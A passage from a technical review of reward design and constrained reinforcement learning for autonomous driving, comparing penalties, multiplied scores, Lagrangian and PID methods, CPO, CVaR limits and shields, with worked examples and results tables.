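| Did its developers tune it until the policy drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper specify the whole problem? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

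The first check concerns reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, so that the policy learns faster. In one paper, the reward penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. A standard safe method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a score that rises as the car nears its goal and is zero once the drive has ended. The discounted sum of these additions over a whole drive is always −Φ(start), whatever route the car takes. They can therefore guide learning without changing how much running a red light reduces the total reward.

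For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway along its route with one that never leaves its parking space. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator paid one point per metre and subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash earned 501 points and the parked car earned none. (One of the seven rewards that failed came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

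The third check asks how often a policy can crash before it would do better to stay parked. This break-even rate is the reward's indifference point. Let G be the return of a drive. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing returned 0.8, a crash −10.1 and staying put until time ran out −1. This makes p 0.835, or about five successes for each crash. The route was about 20 metres long, so a policy that crashed once every 110 metres would have earned as much as one that never moved.

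LeTS-Drive had the strictest reward of the nine, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US drive about 2,000 times that distance between crashes. For the junction reward to require even that level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

An untrained policy facing such a penalty might learn to stay still, so Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Their figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they left out the discount that nearly all the papers used in training. But the gap to human drivers is so wide that different assumptions would hardly close it.

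### How much risk a progress reward buys

The same calculation applies to a more recent reward. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner that proposes a short movement, checks it with a learned collision detector and proposes another if the detector predicts a crash. If the car completes a simulated drive without a collision, the reward is its progress as a share of a human driver's, capped at 1. If it collides, the reward is −1.

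With collision risk p and progress g, the expected reward is (1 − p)g − p. A car that makes full progress gets 1 − 2p on average, and a car that makes 60% of the progress with no collision risk gets 0.6. Full progress therefore has the higher expected reward until its collision risk reaches 20%. It also does better than staying put, which gets 0, until the risk reaches 50%.

This calculation describes the reward, not how the planner drives. Guo and colleagues started from a policy trained by imitation and penalised departures from it during further training. On the Waymo dataset, the imitation policy collided in only 2.34% of test drives and made 95.77% progress. The finished planner collided in 1.68% and made 94.23% progress.

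Guo and colleagues accept the lost progress because safety should come first, but their reward doesn't clearly reflect that priority. It weighs one percentage point of collisions about the same as two points of progress. The planner avoided 0.66 points of collisions, equivalent to about 1.3 points of progress, but lost 1.54 points of progress. If the test measures progress as the reward does, the safer planner receives slightly less reward than the imitation policy, though this is a rough estimate. A larger collision penalty would match the stated priority better.

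Most of the improvement appeared only when the planner could correct itself while driving. Without corrections, the policy trained with reinforcement learning collided in 2.20% of drives. Corrections barely helped the imitation policy, which still collided in 2.31%, so the policy seems to have needed reinforcement learning to use them well.

### Cars that hardly move

The CARLA results in *DriveMind* show how little policies trained on penalties alone move, and what a reward for speed changes:

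| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Share of drives that reached the goal without a collision | Average speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only (TIRL-SAC) | 0.37 | 0% | 0.24 |
| Collision penalty only (TIRL-PPO) | 0.43 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Penalty for undesirable scenes (LORD) | 0.17 | 0% | 0.02 |
| The same, plus a reward for speed (LORD-Speed) | 18.9 | 67% | 2.80 |

LORD has one of the lowest collision speeds in the comparison because its car barely moves. A developer who looked only at collision speed would choose a useless planner. Adding a reward for speed made the car drive, but also made its collisions more severe.

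However, a progress reward doesn't guarantee movement. ASAP-RL, another method in the comparison, rewarded both progress and overtaking, yet its car averaged 1.25 km/h and never completed a route without a collision. When a car barely moves, the cause may be the learning algorithm or its settings as well as the balance of the reward.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, tested the effect of a progress term more directly. Their planner, ZTRS, looks at camera images and picks one of 16,384 ready-made trajectories, each four seconds long. A program scores every trajectory in every training scene, so training can raise the probability of all the good ones at once instead of finding them by trial and error. The researchers trained the planner with three versions of the score, on which 100 is the best result:

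| Terms in the reward | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Adding progress to the reward raised the progress score by 20 points and barely changed the collision score. The full reward gave the best overall score but the worst collision score. Its collision score was 2.2 points below 100, compared with 1.4 points for the reward based on safety alone, which is a large relative increase for something as serious as a collision.

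Even when its reward contained only safety terms, ZTRS made far more progress than the policies in *DriveMind*. This is probably because many of its ready-made trajectories are equally safe, so a reward for safety alone doesn't favor the slow ones. A policy that drives freely for minutes, however, has more chances to collide the further it goes.

A more cautious policy also isn't always safer. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained several algorithms to overtake a slow vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway, with almost no accidents allowed. A cautious policy, trained with a version of the ORAC algorithm, ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test drives and collided in 97. The researchers' own algorithm, COX-Q, never ran out of time and collided in 99. Excluding the drives that timed out, the cautious policy collided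 in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5%. They trained each algorithm only once on this task, so some of the difference may be luck.

### Multiplying progress by safety

Adding up rewards and penalties lets enough progress pay for any violation. Some scores multiply them instead. ZTRS trains on one of these, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which belongs to the NAVSIM benchmark:

EPDMS = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the other terms)

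The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The weighted average covers progress, time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if everyone kept going), lane keeping and comfort. If a plan runs a red light or leaves the drivable area, the term for that violation is 0 and so is the whole score, however much progress the plan makes. Developers therefore don't have to guess a penalty that outweighs the progress. Some other violations, such as hitting a stationary object, only halve the score.

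Results for ZTRS give some idea of what training on this score does. On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, Li, Chang and colleagues compared it with GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that, unlike ZTRS, learned partly from human driving. With the same image network, ZTRS scored 100 for traffic lights on the real scenes and GTRS-Dense scored 99.3. It also stayed in the drivable area more reliably (97.6 against 95.8) but made less progress (66.7 against 72.8). The planners differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain all of the differences in their scores.

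With a multiplied score, the policy can still gain by risking a violation that may not happen. If the score is progress multiplied by 0 for a collision and 1 otherwise, a plan with full progress has a higher expected score than a safe plan with 60% of the progress until its collision risk reaches 40%. With CorrectionPlanner's reward, the limit is 20%, because that reward also subtracts a point for each collision. EPDMS is stricter, since progress is only one part of its average. If progress made up a quarter of that average, the safe plan would score 0.9, and the riskier plan would have a higher expected score only while its risk of scoring 0 was below 10%.

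A plan can also still trade the terms inside the average against each other. It can pass closer to another car and make up for a worse time to collision with more progress, as long as it doesn't hit anything. If every available plan includes an at-fault collision with another vehicle, they all score 0, whether the car hits it at 10 km/h or at 60. The graded measures in nuTonomy's rulebooks avoid these ties because a less severe violation still counts as better.

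EPDMS also rates only four seconds of driving, so a plan that would carry the car over a stop line after five seconds isn't penalized for running the red light. A planner that replans several times a second may correct this in time, but the score doesn't measure whether the car can still brake.

CARLA's driving score is also a product, but even running a red light only lowers it. If the factor for a red light were 0.7, a car that ran one light and finished its route would score 70, the same as a car that obeyed every light but completed only 70% of its route before time ran out. This is how the two Tartu models ended up with nearly equal scores on the Leaderboard routes.

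CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA and nuPlan simulators, applies this idea in training. It is rewarded mainly for completing its route, and an infraction either shrinks that reward or ends the drive. Developers have fewer weights to tune than with a long sum of separate rewards, but they still choose how much each lesser infraction reduces the reward.

A multiplied term also can't veto the whole reward when other terms are added to it. The reward in *DriveMind* multiplies four scores, for speed, lane centring, heading and stability, and the paper calls the product a hard safety veto. But the reward then adds three other terms, which can stay positive when the product is 0. When the researchers removed the product in an ablation, the car slowed to 0.58 km/h. They took this as evidence for the veto, but removing the product also removed the reward for speed, which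 could explain the slowdown by itself.

### When one violation is cheaper than another

When Li, Kooij and Spaan penalised collisions more than leaving the road in the SMARTS driving simulator, the car would drive off the road to get the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid the collision. For example, if the penalty is 10 points for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, the car loses fewer points on average by leaving the road whenever the risk of a collision is above 50%. The problem was worst when avoiding the collision took a series of well-timed actions, which are harder to learn than a single turn of the wheel.

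They settled on a cost of 10 for every unsafe event. They also ended the drive whenever the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side, because cars that left the road early in training would otherwise stay there and fill the training data with useless examples. They discuss these trials only briefly and give no numbers, so we don't know how often the cars left the road.

When a collision is unavoidable, a driver should prefer an empty verge to another car, but a planner trained with equal penalties can't learn that preference. Developers who need it could keep the penalties unequal and check in test drives whether the car leaves the road when it could have braked.

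Unequal penalties can also arise by accident. CIRL, one of the planners in Knox and colleagues' review, lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for overlapping the oncoming lane. The simulator applied the lane penalty every tenth of a second, so one second in the oncoming lane lost the planner 1,000 points, ten times the one-time penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A collision also ended the drive, so the planner lost its future reward as well. Another planner in the review lost 10 points for running a red light and 50 for running out of time. If its time was nearly up at a red light, it would lose fewer points by running the light.

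Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. Such prices help keep different harms in proportion, but they don't make a rule binding. If time is worth $30 an hour, waiting half a minute at a red light costs 25 cents. If we ignore injuries, damage and fines, running the light would then pay whenever the added risk of killing someone was below about 1 in 46 million, as it might well be on an empty street at night.

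### Gated and separate rewards

Two designs from 2026 try to keep progress from paying for violations. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, put a gate on the progress reward. Their planner first proposes a trajectory and then corrects its positions and headings. In the last round of training for the positions, the reward is

R + λ · gate · EP(2 − EP)

R is PDMS, the older version of EPDMS, and EP is progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate is 1 if the plan has perfect scores for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the size of the bonus.

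The gate denies the bonus to a plan with a close pass, which plain PDMS would let the plan offset with progress. The shape of the bonus also discourages risking a gate failure to make more progress. A plan that passes the gate with 60% progress gets 0.84 of the full bonus, so aiming for full progress gives a higher expected bonus only if the risk of failing the gate is below 16%. If the bonus were proportional to progress, that limit would be 40%.

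The measured effect was tiny. Ma and colleagues trained with four values of λ and tested the results on 12,146 scenes:

| λ | PDMS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.738 |
| 0.5 | 88.749 |
| 1 | 88.840 |
| 2 | 88.720 |

The best value raised the score by only 0.1 points. This gain could easily be chance, because the uncertainty was a few tenths of a point either way when Ma and colleagues compared complete versions of their planner.

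They also tried subtracting extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The penalties raised the average risk cost (a measure of these two failures) from 0.0567 to 0.0575 when applied to the positions, and to 0.0585 when applied to the headings. With the penalties on headings, the number of scenes with an imperfect collision score fell from 204 to 201, but the number with an imperfect road score rose from 497 to 522. These differences are also small, but they give no sign that the extra penalties helped. One possible reason is that a slight shift of the path can switch a plan from safe to unsafe, so the penalty gives little indication of which way to correct the path.

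Li, Kooij and Spaan instead separate progress from safety. Their reward contains only the distance travelled and 30 points for reaching the goal. Unsafe events go into a separate total, which the learning algorithm has to keep below a limit while it maximises the reward. Developers no longer set a fixed amount of progress that offsets a collision. At a simulated junction without traffic lights, their algorithm, COX-Q, collided in 12 of 2,000 test drives, left the road in 2 and never ran out of time. SACLag, an older algorithm with the same separation, collided in 33 and drove against the direction of traffic in 18, so the result also depends on how well an algorithm enforces the limit.

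Neither design would teach a car to stop at a red light. The gate in *CARE-Drive* has no term for traffic lights, the SMARTS junctions have no lights, and CorrectionPlanner's reward covers only collisions and progress. A car trained on any of these could run a red light on an empty road without losing any reward, unless it had learned to stop by imitation. EPDMS is the only NAVSIM score that includes traffic-light compliance.

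## Training under explicit constraints

COX-Q's separate limit on unsafe events makes its training problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a cost c for each step and a limit d. Training looks for the policy π that

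maximises J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all the simulated drives, or episodes, that the policy might produce. If the cost is 1 each time the car runs a red light and costs are not discounted, J_C is the average number of red lights the car runs per episode. A limit of 0.01 then allows, on average, one violation per hundred episodes.

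The cost counts only the violations that the simulator's rule detects. If the rule detects half of all violations, a policy that just meets the limit of 0.01 actually runs two red lights per hundred episodes. Even a limit of zero would have permitted the Tartu cars' detours round the stop line.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which combines the reward and the constraint in one formula:

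L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ works like a penalty for each unit of cost, but the algorithm sets it instead of the developers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the program averages their costs to estimate J_C.
2. The program replaces λ with max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)), where K is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero.
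3. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost.

In the earlier red-light example, with a reward of 100 points beyond the light, a half-minute wait and a simulator that detects half of all violations, running the light earns more than waiting as long as the penalty λ is below 52 points. Suppose every episode contains one such light, the limit is 0.1 detected violations per episode, K is 10 and λ starts at 0. At first the car runs every light, so the simulator detects an average of 0.5 violations per episode and λ rises by 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 points per round. After 13 rounds λ reaches 52, and running the light no longer earns more than waiting. In a town with longer red phases, λ would keep rising until it was high enough to remove the advantage there too.

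But a policy takes time to change. If the car needs ten more rounds to learn to wait, λ will have reached 92 by then. With no violations, λ falls by only 1 point per round, so it takes another 41 rounds before running the light scores higher than waiting and the cycle restarts. The car meets its limit on average over a whole cycle, but at any given moment it runs either every light or none, so developers who stop training at the wrong time get a car that runs every light.

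Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw swings or overshoot of this kind in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. A larger K reduced the swings, but the robots then earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Their solution is a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering that combines three terms:

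λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current excess of cost over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The original method uses only the running sum, so it reacts late and keeps penalizing the policy for old violations. In the red-light example, a K_P of 100 would add 40 points to the multiplier at once, so it would reach 52 after 3 rounds instead of 13. Those points would disappear as soon as the violations stopped. The ∂ term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

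In a task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations and kept the reward high. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports even less oscillation, but only in simulation.

### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, restricts each change to the policy instead of adjusting a penalty. As *TRC* (2023) sets out, each update looks for the new policy π′ with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

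J_C(π) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between π and π′ ≤ δ

A_C is the cost advantage, which is how much more future cost an action leads to than the old policy's average from the same state. The first condition therefore requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within the limit. KL divergence measures how differently two policies choose their actions. The second condition uses it to keep the new policy within a "trust region" close to the old one, because the prediction relies on episodes driven with the old policy.

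The prediction can still be wrong. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) bounds the error at √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest change in expected cost that the update causes in any single state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 14ε. If the limit is 0.01, the possible error is larger than the limit unless ε is below about 0.0007. In practice, the cost of a policy trained with CPO tends to swing above and below the limit, partly because the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit.

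Milosevic and colleagues' own method, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the trust region. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, and the weighted sum must stay below δ. With a logarithmic barrier, the term is

B = −ln(1 − u) − u

where u is the share of the remaining margin (the gap between the current cost and the limit) that the update is predicted to use. Using half of the margin gives B = 0.19, using 90% gives 1.40, and using all of it gives infinity. With δ = 0.01 and a weight of 1 on the barrier, no update may use more than about 13% of the margin, so the policy approaches the limit in smaller and smaller steps. If estimation errors push it over the limit anyway, the algorithm ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. In the experiments, it went back to pursuing reward once the cost was below 80% of the limit.

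Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO, with a milder barrier than the logarithm, to nine other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks. C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the best of them and finished below the cost limit, while CPO finished above it. A Lagrangian version of the same basic algorithm also finished below the limit, but exceeded it more during training.

### How a policy can meet its limit and pass every school bus

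All of these methods limit the average number of violations per episode. Suppose the limit is 0.01, and the car meets a stopped school bus in 1 episode of 500. A policy that passes the bus every time and breaks no other rule averages 1/500 = 0.002 violations per episode, a fifth of the limit. The multiplier falls by 0.008 × K in every round until it reaches zero. From then on, the policy trains on reward alone, which favors passing the bus because it saves time. Over a million episodes, the policy would pass 2,000 buses. CPO and C-TRPO wouldn't prevent this either, because the policy is well within the limit.

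The problem remains if common violations use up the rest of the limit. The multiplier then stays above zero, but it applies the same penalty to every violation. Suppose λ is 30, so each violation loses 30 points, the reward beyond each obstacle is 100 points, and the simulator detects every violation. Waiting half a minute at a red light reduces the car's reward by 26 points, so it waits. Waiting a minute behind a school bus reduces it by 45 points, so the car passes the bus. The policy breaks the rule wherever doing so saves the most time.

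A stricter limit helps only if training can measure such a low rate. A policy that passes every bus would exceed a limit of 0.001, but a batch of 1,000 episodes contains two buses on average, and about one batch in seven contains none. After a batch with no buses, the multiplier falls even though the policy is no better. With a limit of zero, the running sum of excess cost can never fall, because costs are never negative. This may be one reason training did not converge when Wang and colleagues tried a limit of zero for motorway rules.

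A policy can do much worse in some scenes than its average cost suggests. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained policies on 5,000 scenes of recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on 1,000 others. A collision or leaving the road added 2 points to a scene's cost. The CPO policy's cost averaged 2.00 per scene, with a standard deviation of 6.38, so some scenes must have had costs many times the average.

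### Limits that a rare situation can break

Developers can limit a different quantity, one that a rare situation can push over the limit. For the policy that passes every school bus, the candidates look like this:

| Quantity to limit | Value for this policy | Above 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations per episode | 0.002 | no |
| Share of episodes with a violation | 0.002 | no |
| Average over the worst half of episodes | 0.004 | no |
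| Average over the worst tenth of episodes | 0.02 | yes |
| Average over episodes with a school bus | 1 | yes |
| Expected violations once the bus is in view | 1 | yes |

The second row is a chance constraint, which Jiang and colleagues write as P(D > c_max) ≤ α, where D is the total cost of an episode. It can rule out episodes with a very high cost, but it doesn't help here because so few episodes contain a bus.

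The next two rows use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share α of episodes. In this example, CVaR is 0.002/α, so the limit takes effect only when α is below 0.2. Developers therefore need a rough idea of how rare the situation is to choose α.

They also need a good estimate of the tail. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the mean and standard deviation, assuming that total costs follow a bell curve. A bell curve is a poor fit for a cost that is nearly always zero and occasionally large. In the bus example, the formula gives 0.038 for the worst half of episodes, almost ten times the true value, so the constraint would take effect after all. But for the worst 1 in 500 episodes, it gives 0.14 when the true value is 1.

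The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for each situation. Both Stooke and colleagues and Milosevic and colleagues define the CMDP with several costs, each with its own limit. Developers can count school bus violations separately and allow, for example, 0.01 per encounter. The multiplier for buses then rises when the car exceeds that limit, regardless of what it does at red lights. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01, developers need about 300 encounters without a violation, which would take 150,000 ordinary episodes. Putting a bus in every tenth training episode is quicker. This remedy covers only the situations that somebody has listed.

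A constraint on every reachable state needs no such list. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, propose it because limits on averages leave room for dangerous behaviour in rare situations. Their condition is

Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε for every state s and action a that the policy can reach

where Q_C is the expected future cost after taking action a in state s. Once the bus is in view, a policy that is going to pass it has an expected cost of 1, so it breaks the condition no matter how rare buses are.

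Zhou and colleagues contrast their condition with a stricter one that bans risky states. When two vehicles meet in a narrow corridor, entering is always riskier than yielding, so a ban would keep the car out. Their condition lets the car enter if its policy can get through the corridor safely.

A constraint on every state needs a multiplier for every state, which in practice a neural network can provide. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) trains a driving planner this way. Its multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite where the constraint only just holds, and infinite where no safe action exists. The program treats any value above a threshold as infinite. Such a network still has to learn from the states that come up in training, so it gets few examples of buses if only 1 episode in 500 has one, although buses and red lights no longer share one allowance.

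### Objective Suppression

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, Objective Suppression, reduces the influence of the reward wherever it predicts risk, which avoids training a separate network for the multipliers. It multiplies the reward's part of the training signal by exp(−κ × risk), where risk is the sum of expected future costs and κ is a setting. With κ = 3, the reward keeps 74% of its influence at a risk of 0.1 and 5% at a risk of 1. A policy about to pass a school bus would therefore learn mostly from the cost.

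They combined this with Recovery RL, an older method in which a second policy, trained to avoid violations, takes over when the predicted risk is too high. This resembles the filters that check a planner's actions on the road. They tested the combination on Safe Bench, a set of hazardous scenarios in the CARLA simulator, where the reward is for progress along the route:

| Method | Reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane violations |
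|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

Objective Suppression cut collisions by two-thirds compared with Recovery RL alone. It also cut reward by a third, a loss Zhou and colleagues call small. If reward is roughly proportional to distance, collisions per kilometre fell by only about half, and the rest of the improvement came from driving shorter distances. The size of the reward loss is uncertain because they trained each method three times and Recovery RL's reward varied widely between runs.

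Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant on Nuro's own driving data. Compared with Recovery RL, it reduced harsh braking by 38% and the vehicles travelled further, but it reduced the collision rate by only 2%, far less than on Safe Bench. Nuro then used the method on real vehicles. They report that its performance matched the simulation, but give no figures from the road.

### When constraints conflict

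In Zhou and colleagues' other test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target under two constraints, avoiding moving obstacles and not collapsing. When they gave collapsing a high weight in Recovery RL's second policy, the robot ignored the obstacles, and when they gave it a low weight, the robot tended to collapse in front of them. Similarly, cars in SMARTS had driven off the road to avoid the higher penalty for a collision.

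| Method | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

Objective Suppression with κ = 3 avoided a third of the collisions with almost no increase in collapses. With κ = 1, the robot hit even fewer obstacles but collapsed more often. It is odd that the lower setting gave fewer collisions, since it suppresses the reward less. Zhou and colleagues say the effect of κ needs more study.

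Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. If a child runs out from between parked cars, braking may not prevent a collision and swerving may put the car in the oncoming lane. A CMDP with a strict limit on each violation has no solution in that state, and the multipliers keep growing. The car's behavior then depends on which multiplier grows faster. Developers who want the car to choose the lesser harm still have to rank the violations and measure their severity, as nuTonomy did with its rulebooks.

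### Traffic rules as constraints

Wang and colleagues trained and tested policies on their three motorway rules in 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, made from the highD dataset's 16.5 hours of drone recordings from Germany. In each scenario, the policy replaced one recorded vehicle and had to reach that vehicle's final position. The reward covered arrival, collisions and leaving the road. The cost covered only the three rules and had a limit of 7.5, which allows 0.3 seconds of rule-breaking per drive if we ignore discounting. A PID controller set the multiplier, and the constraint applied to the cost's CVaR instead of its average.

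On the scenarios kept for testing, the results for two values of α were:

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | Complied with all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, α = 0.9 | 91.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 89% |
| Wang and colleagues, α = 0.5 | 91.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 91% |
| WCSAC (an older method), α = 0.9 | 81.0% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 91% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 47.3% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 91% |

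All four policies broke the rules less often than the recorded human drivers did, but still broke them about a tenth of the time. The lower α, which is meant to make a policy more cautious, was associated with more collisions and more cars leaving the road. Collisions were part of the reward, not of the cost, so caution about the cost did nothing to prevent them. However, Wang and colleagues trained each version only twice. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths without reacting to the policy, which made the scenarios harder.

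A limit on total cost can also be misleading, because an episode that ends early, such as when the car leaves the road, gives the car less time to break the speed limit. WCSAC's policies had slightly lower total costs in training, but their episodes ended earlier and their cost per step was higher.

### Long- and short-term constraints

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint on the near future to the usual one on average cost. A state counts as infeasible if, for example, the car is going too fast or is about to hit something. A second network is trained to predict whether the car will avoid such states over the next five steps. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and the short-term one rises when the car gets into danger, even if it hasn't hit anything.

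They trained the policy on 20 random maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested it on 20 new ones. A collision or leaving the lane cost 1 point:

| Method | Reached destination | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| EPO (one fixed penalty) | 73% | 4.29 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

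The new method had the best result in both columns. But its cost was still more than one collision or lane departure per episode, and a car that reached its destination may still have collided on the way. In a separate test at intersections, the car arrived in all 50 episodes, with an average cost of 0.64.

EPO's average cost was lower both at those intersections, at 0.46, and at roundabouts, at 0.60 against 0.88. EPO reached the destination less often in both, partly because it left its lane to avoid other vehicles. Hu and colleagues explain that their own car was more cautious and that other vehicles ran into it while it waited to give way. The simulated traffic didn't react intelligently, so human drivers might have avoided some of these crashes.

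Both multipliers apply to all situations at once. The short-term constraint can give the policy an earlier signal, but a rare situation still contributes little to the multiplier, as in the school bus example.

### Constrained exploration in SMARTS

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to reduce violations during training as well as after it. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it also learns from stored episodes that earlier versions of the policy drove. It therefore needs fewer new episodes, but it collects them with a policy that explores more than the one it is training, so a limit on the trained policy doesn't automatically apply to those episodes. When the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions predicted to lower the cost without lowering the reward. It also takes smaller exploratory steps when a full one would exceed the limit.

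The table adds up the results for overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction, with 2,000 test drives in each. Unsafe events in testing include driving against the traffic:

| Algorithm | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test drives | Timeouts in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
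| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had the fewest unsafe events in testing, although CAL had fewer in training. The PID method did worst, but it is the only one in the table that can't reuse old episodes, so 512,000 steps of training may have been too few for it.

None of the algorithms came close to the limit. Li and colleagues set it at a cost of 0.01 per episode and gave each unsafe event a cost of 10. That allows one event per thousand drives, or 6 in the whole test, but COX-Q had 138. They chose a limit near zero so that reward and safety would conflict often, and they expected the cost to stay above it during training. SMARTS also lets other vehicles change lanes without signalling, which makes some collisions hard to avoid. Even so, writing a limit into the training problem does not guarantee that the trained policy will meet it.

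### What is guaranteed

The Lagrangian method guarantees very little during training. Proofs that it eventually reaches a policy within the limit assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may therefore break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised form of C-TRPO stays within the limit throughout training, provided that it starts there, knows its costs exactly and changes the policy in infinitely small steps. They did not analyse how large the errors can be in the practical version, which has to estimate costs from a limited number of episodes. These differences matter most to a company that trains its policy on real roads, where violations can hurt people, unlike in a simulator.

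A CMDP solution can guarantee at most that the average cost stays below the limit in traffic like the simulator's. Developers can check this with fresh simulated episodes, but they can't infer from a good average how the car behaves at a school bus.

Outside the simulator, there is no guarantee, and results can change even between two sets of recorded traffic. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained and tested the same algorithms separately on Waymo's data and on nuPlan recordings from Boston:

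| Policy | Cost on Waymo data | Arrived | Cost on nuPlan data | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |
| CPO | 2.00 | 88% | 3.26 | 79% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 2.03 | 81% | 1.57 | 72% |
| TRPO with a PID Lagrangian | 1.15 | 67% | 2.49 | 52% |

The PID method had the lowest cost of the three algorithms on Waymo's data, but PPO with a Lagrangian had the lowest on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya then gave each policy an extra input, a forecast of how many steps remained before the next violation. This lowered CPO's cost on Waymo's data from 2.00 to 1.52 but more than doubled the PID method's cost on nuPlan, from 2.49 to 5.17.

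## Blocking unsafe actions on the road

A policy that meets its limit on average can still run a red light. A shield, or safety filter, checks each action just before the car carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. The check works the same way whether the unsafe action came from a badly chosen reward, a gap in the training data or a multiplier that had fallen to zero.

### From a rule to a set of safe actions

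*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simple model of the surroundings. Developers write the rule in temporal logic, like the earlier formula for stop signs. The rule has to forbid something, such as crossing the line on red, so that any violation happens at a definite moment. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the drive and enters an error state if the car breaks the rule.

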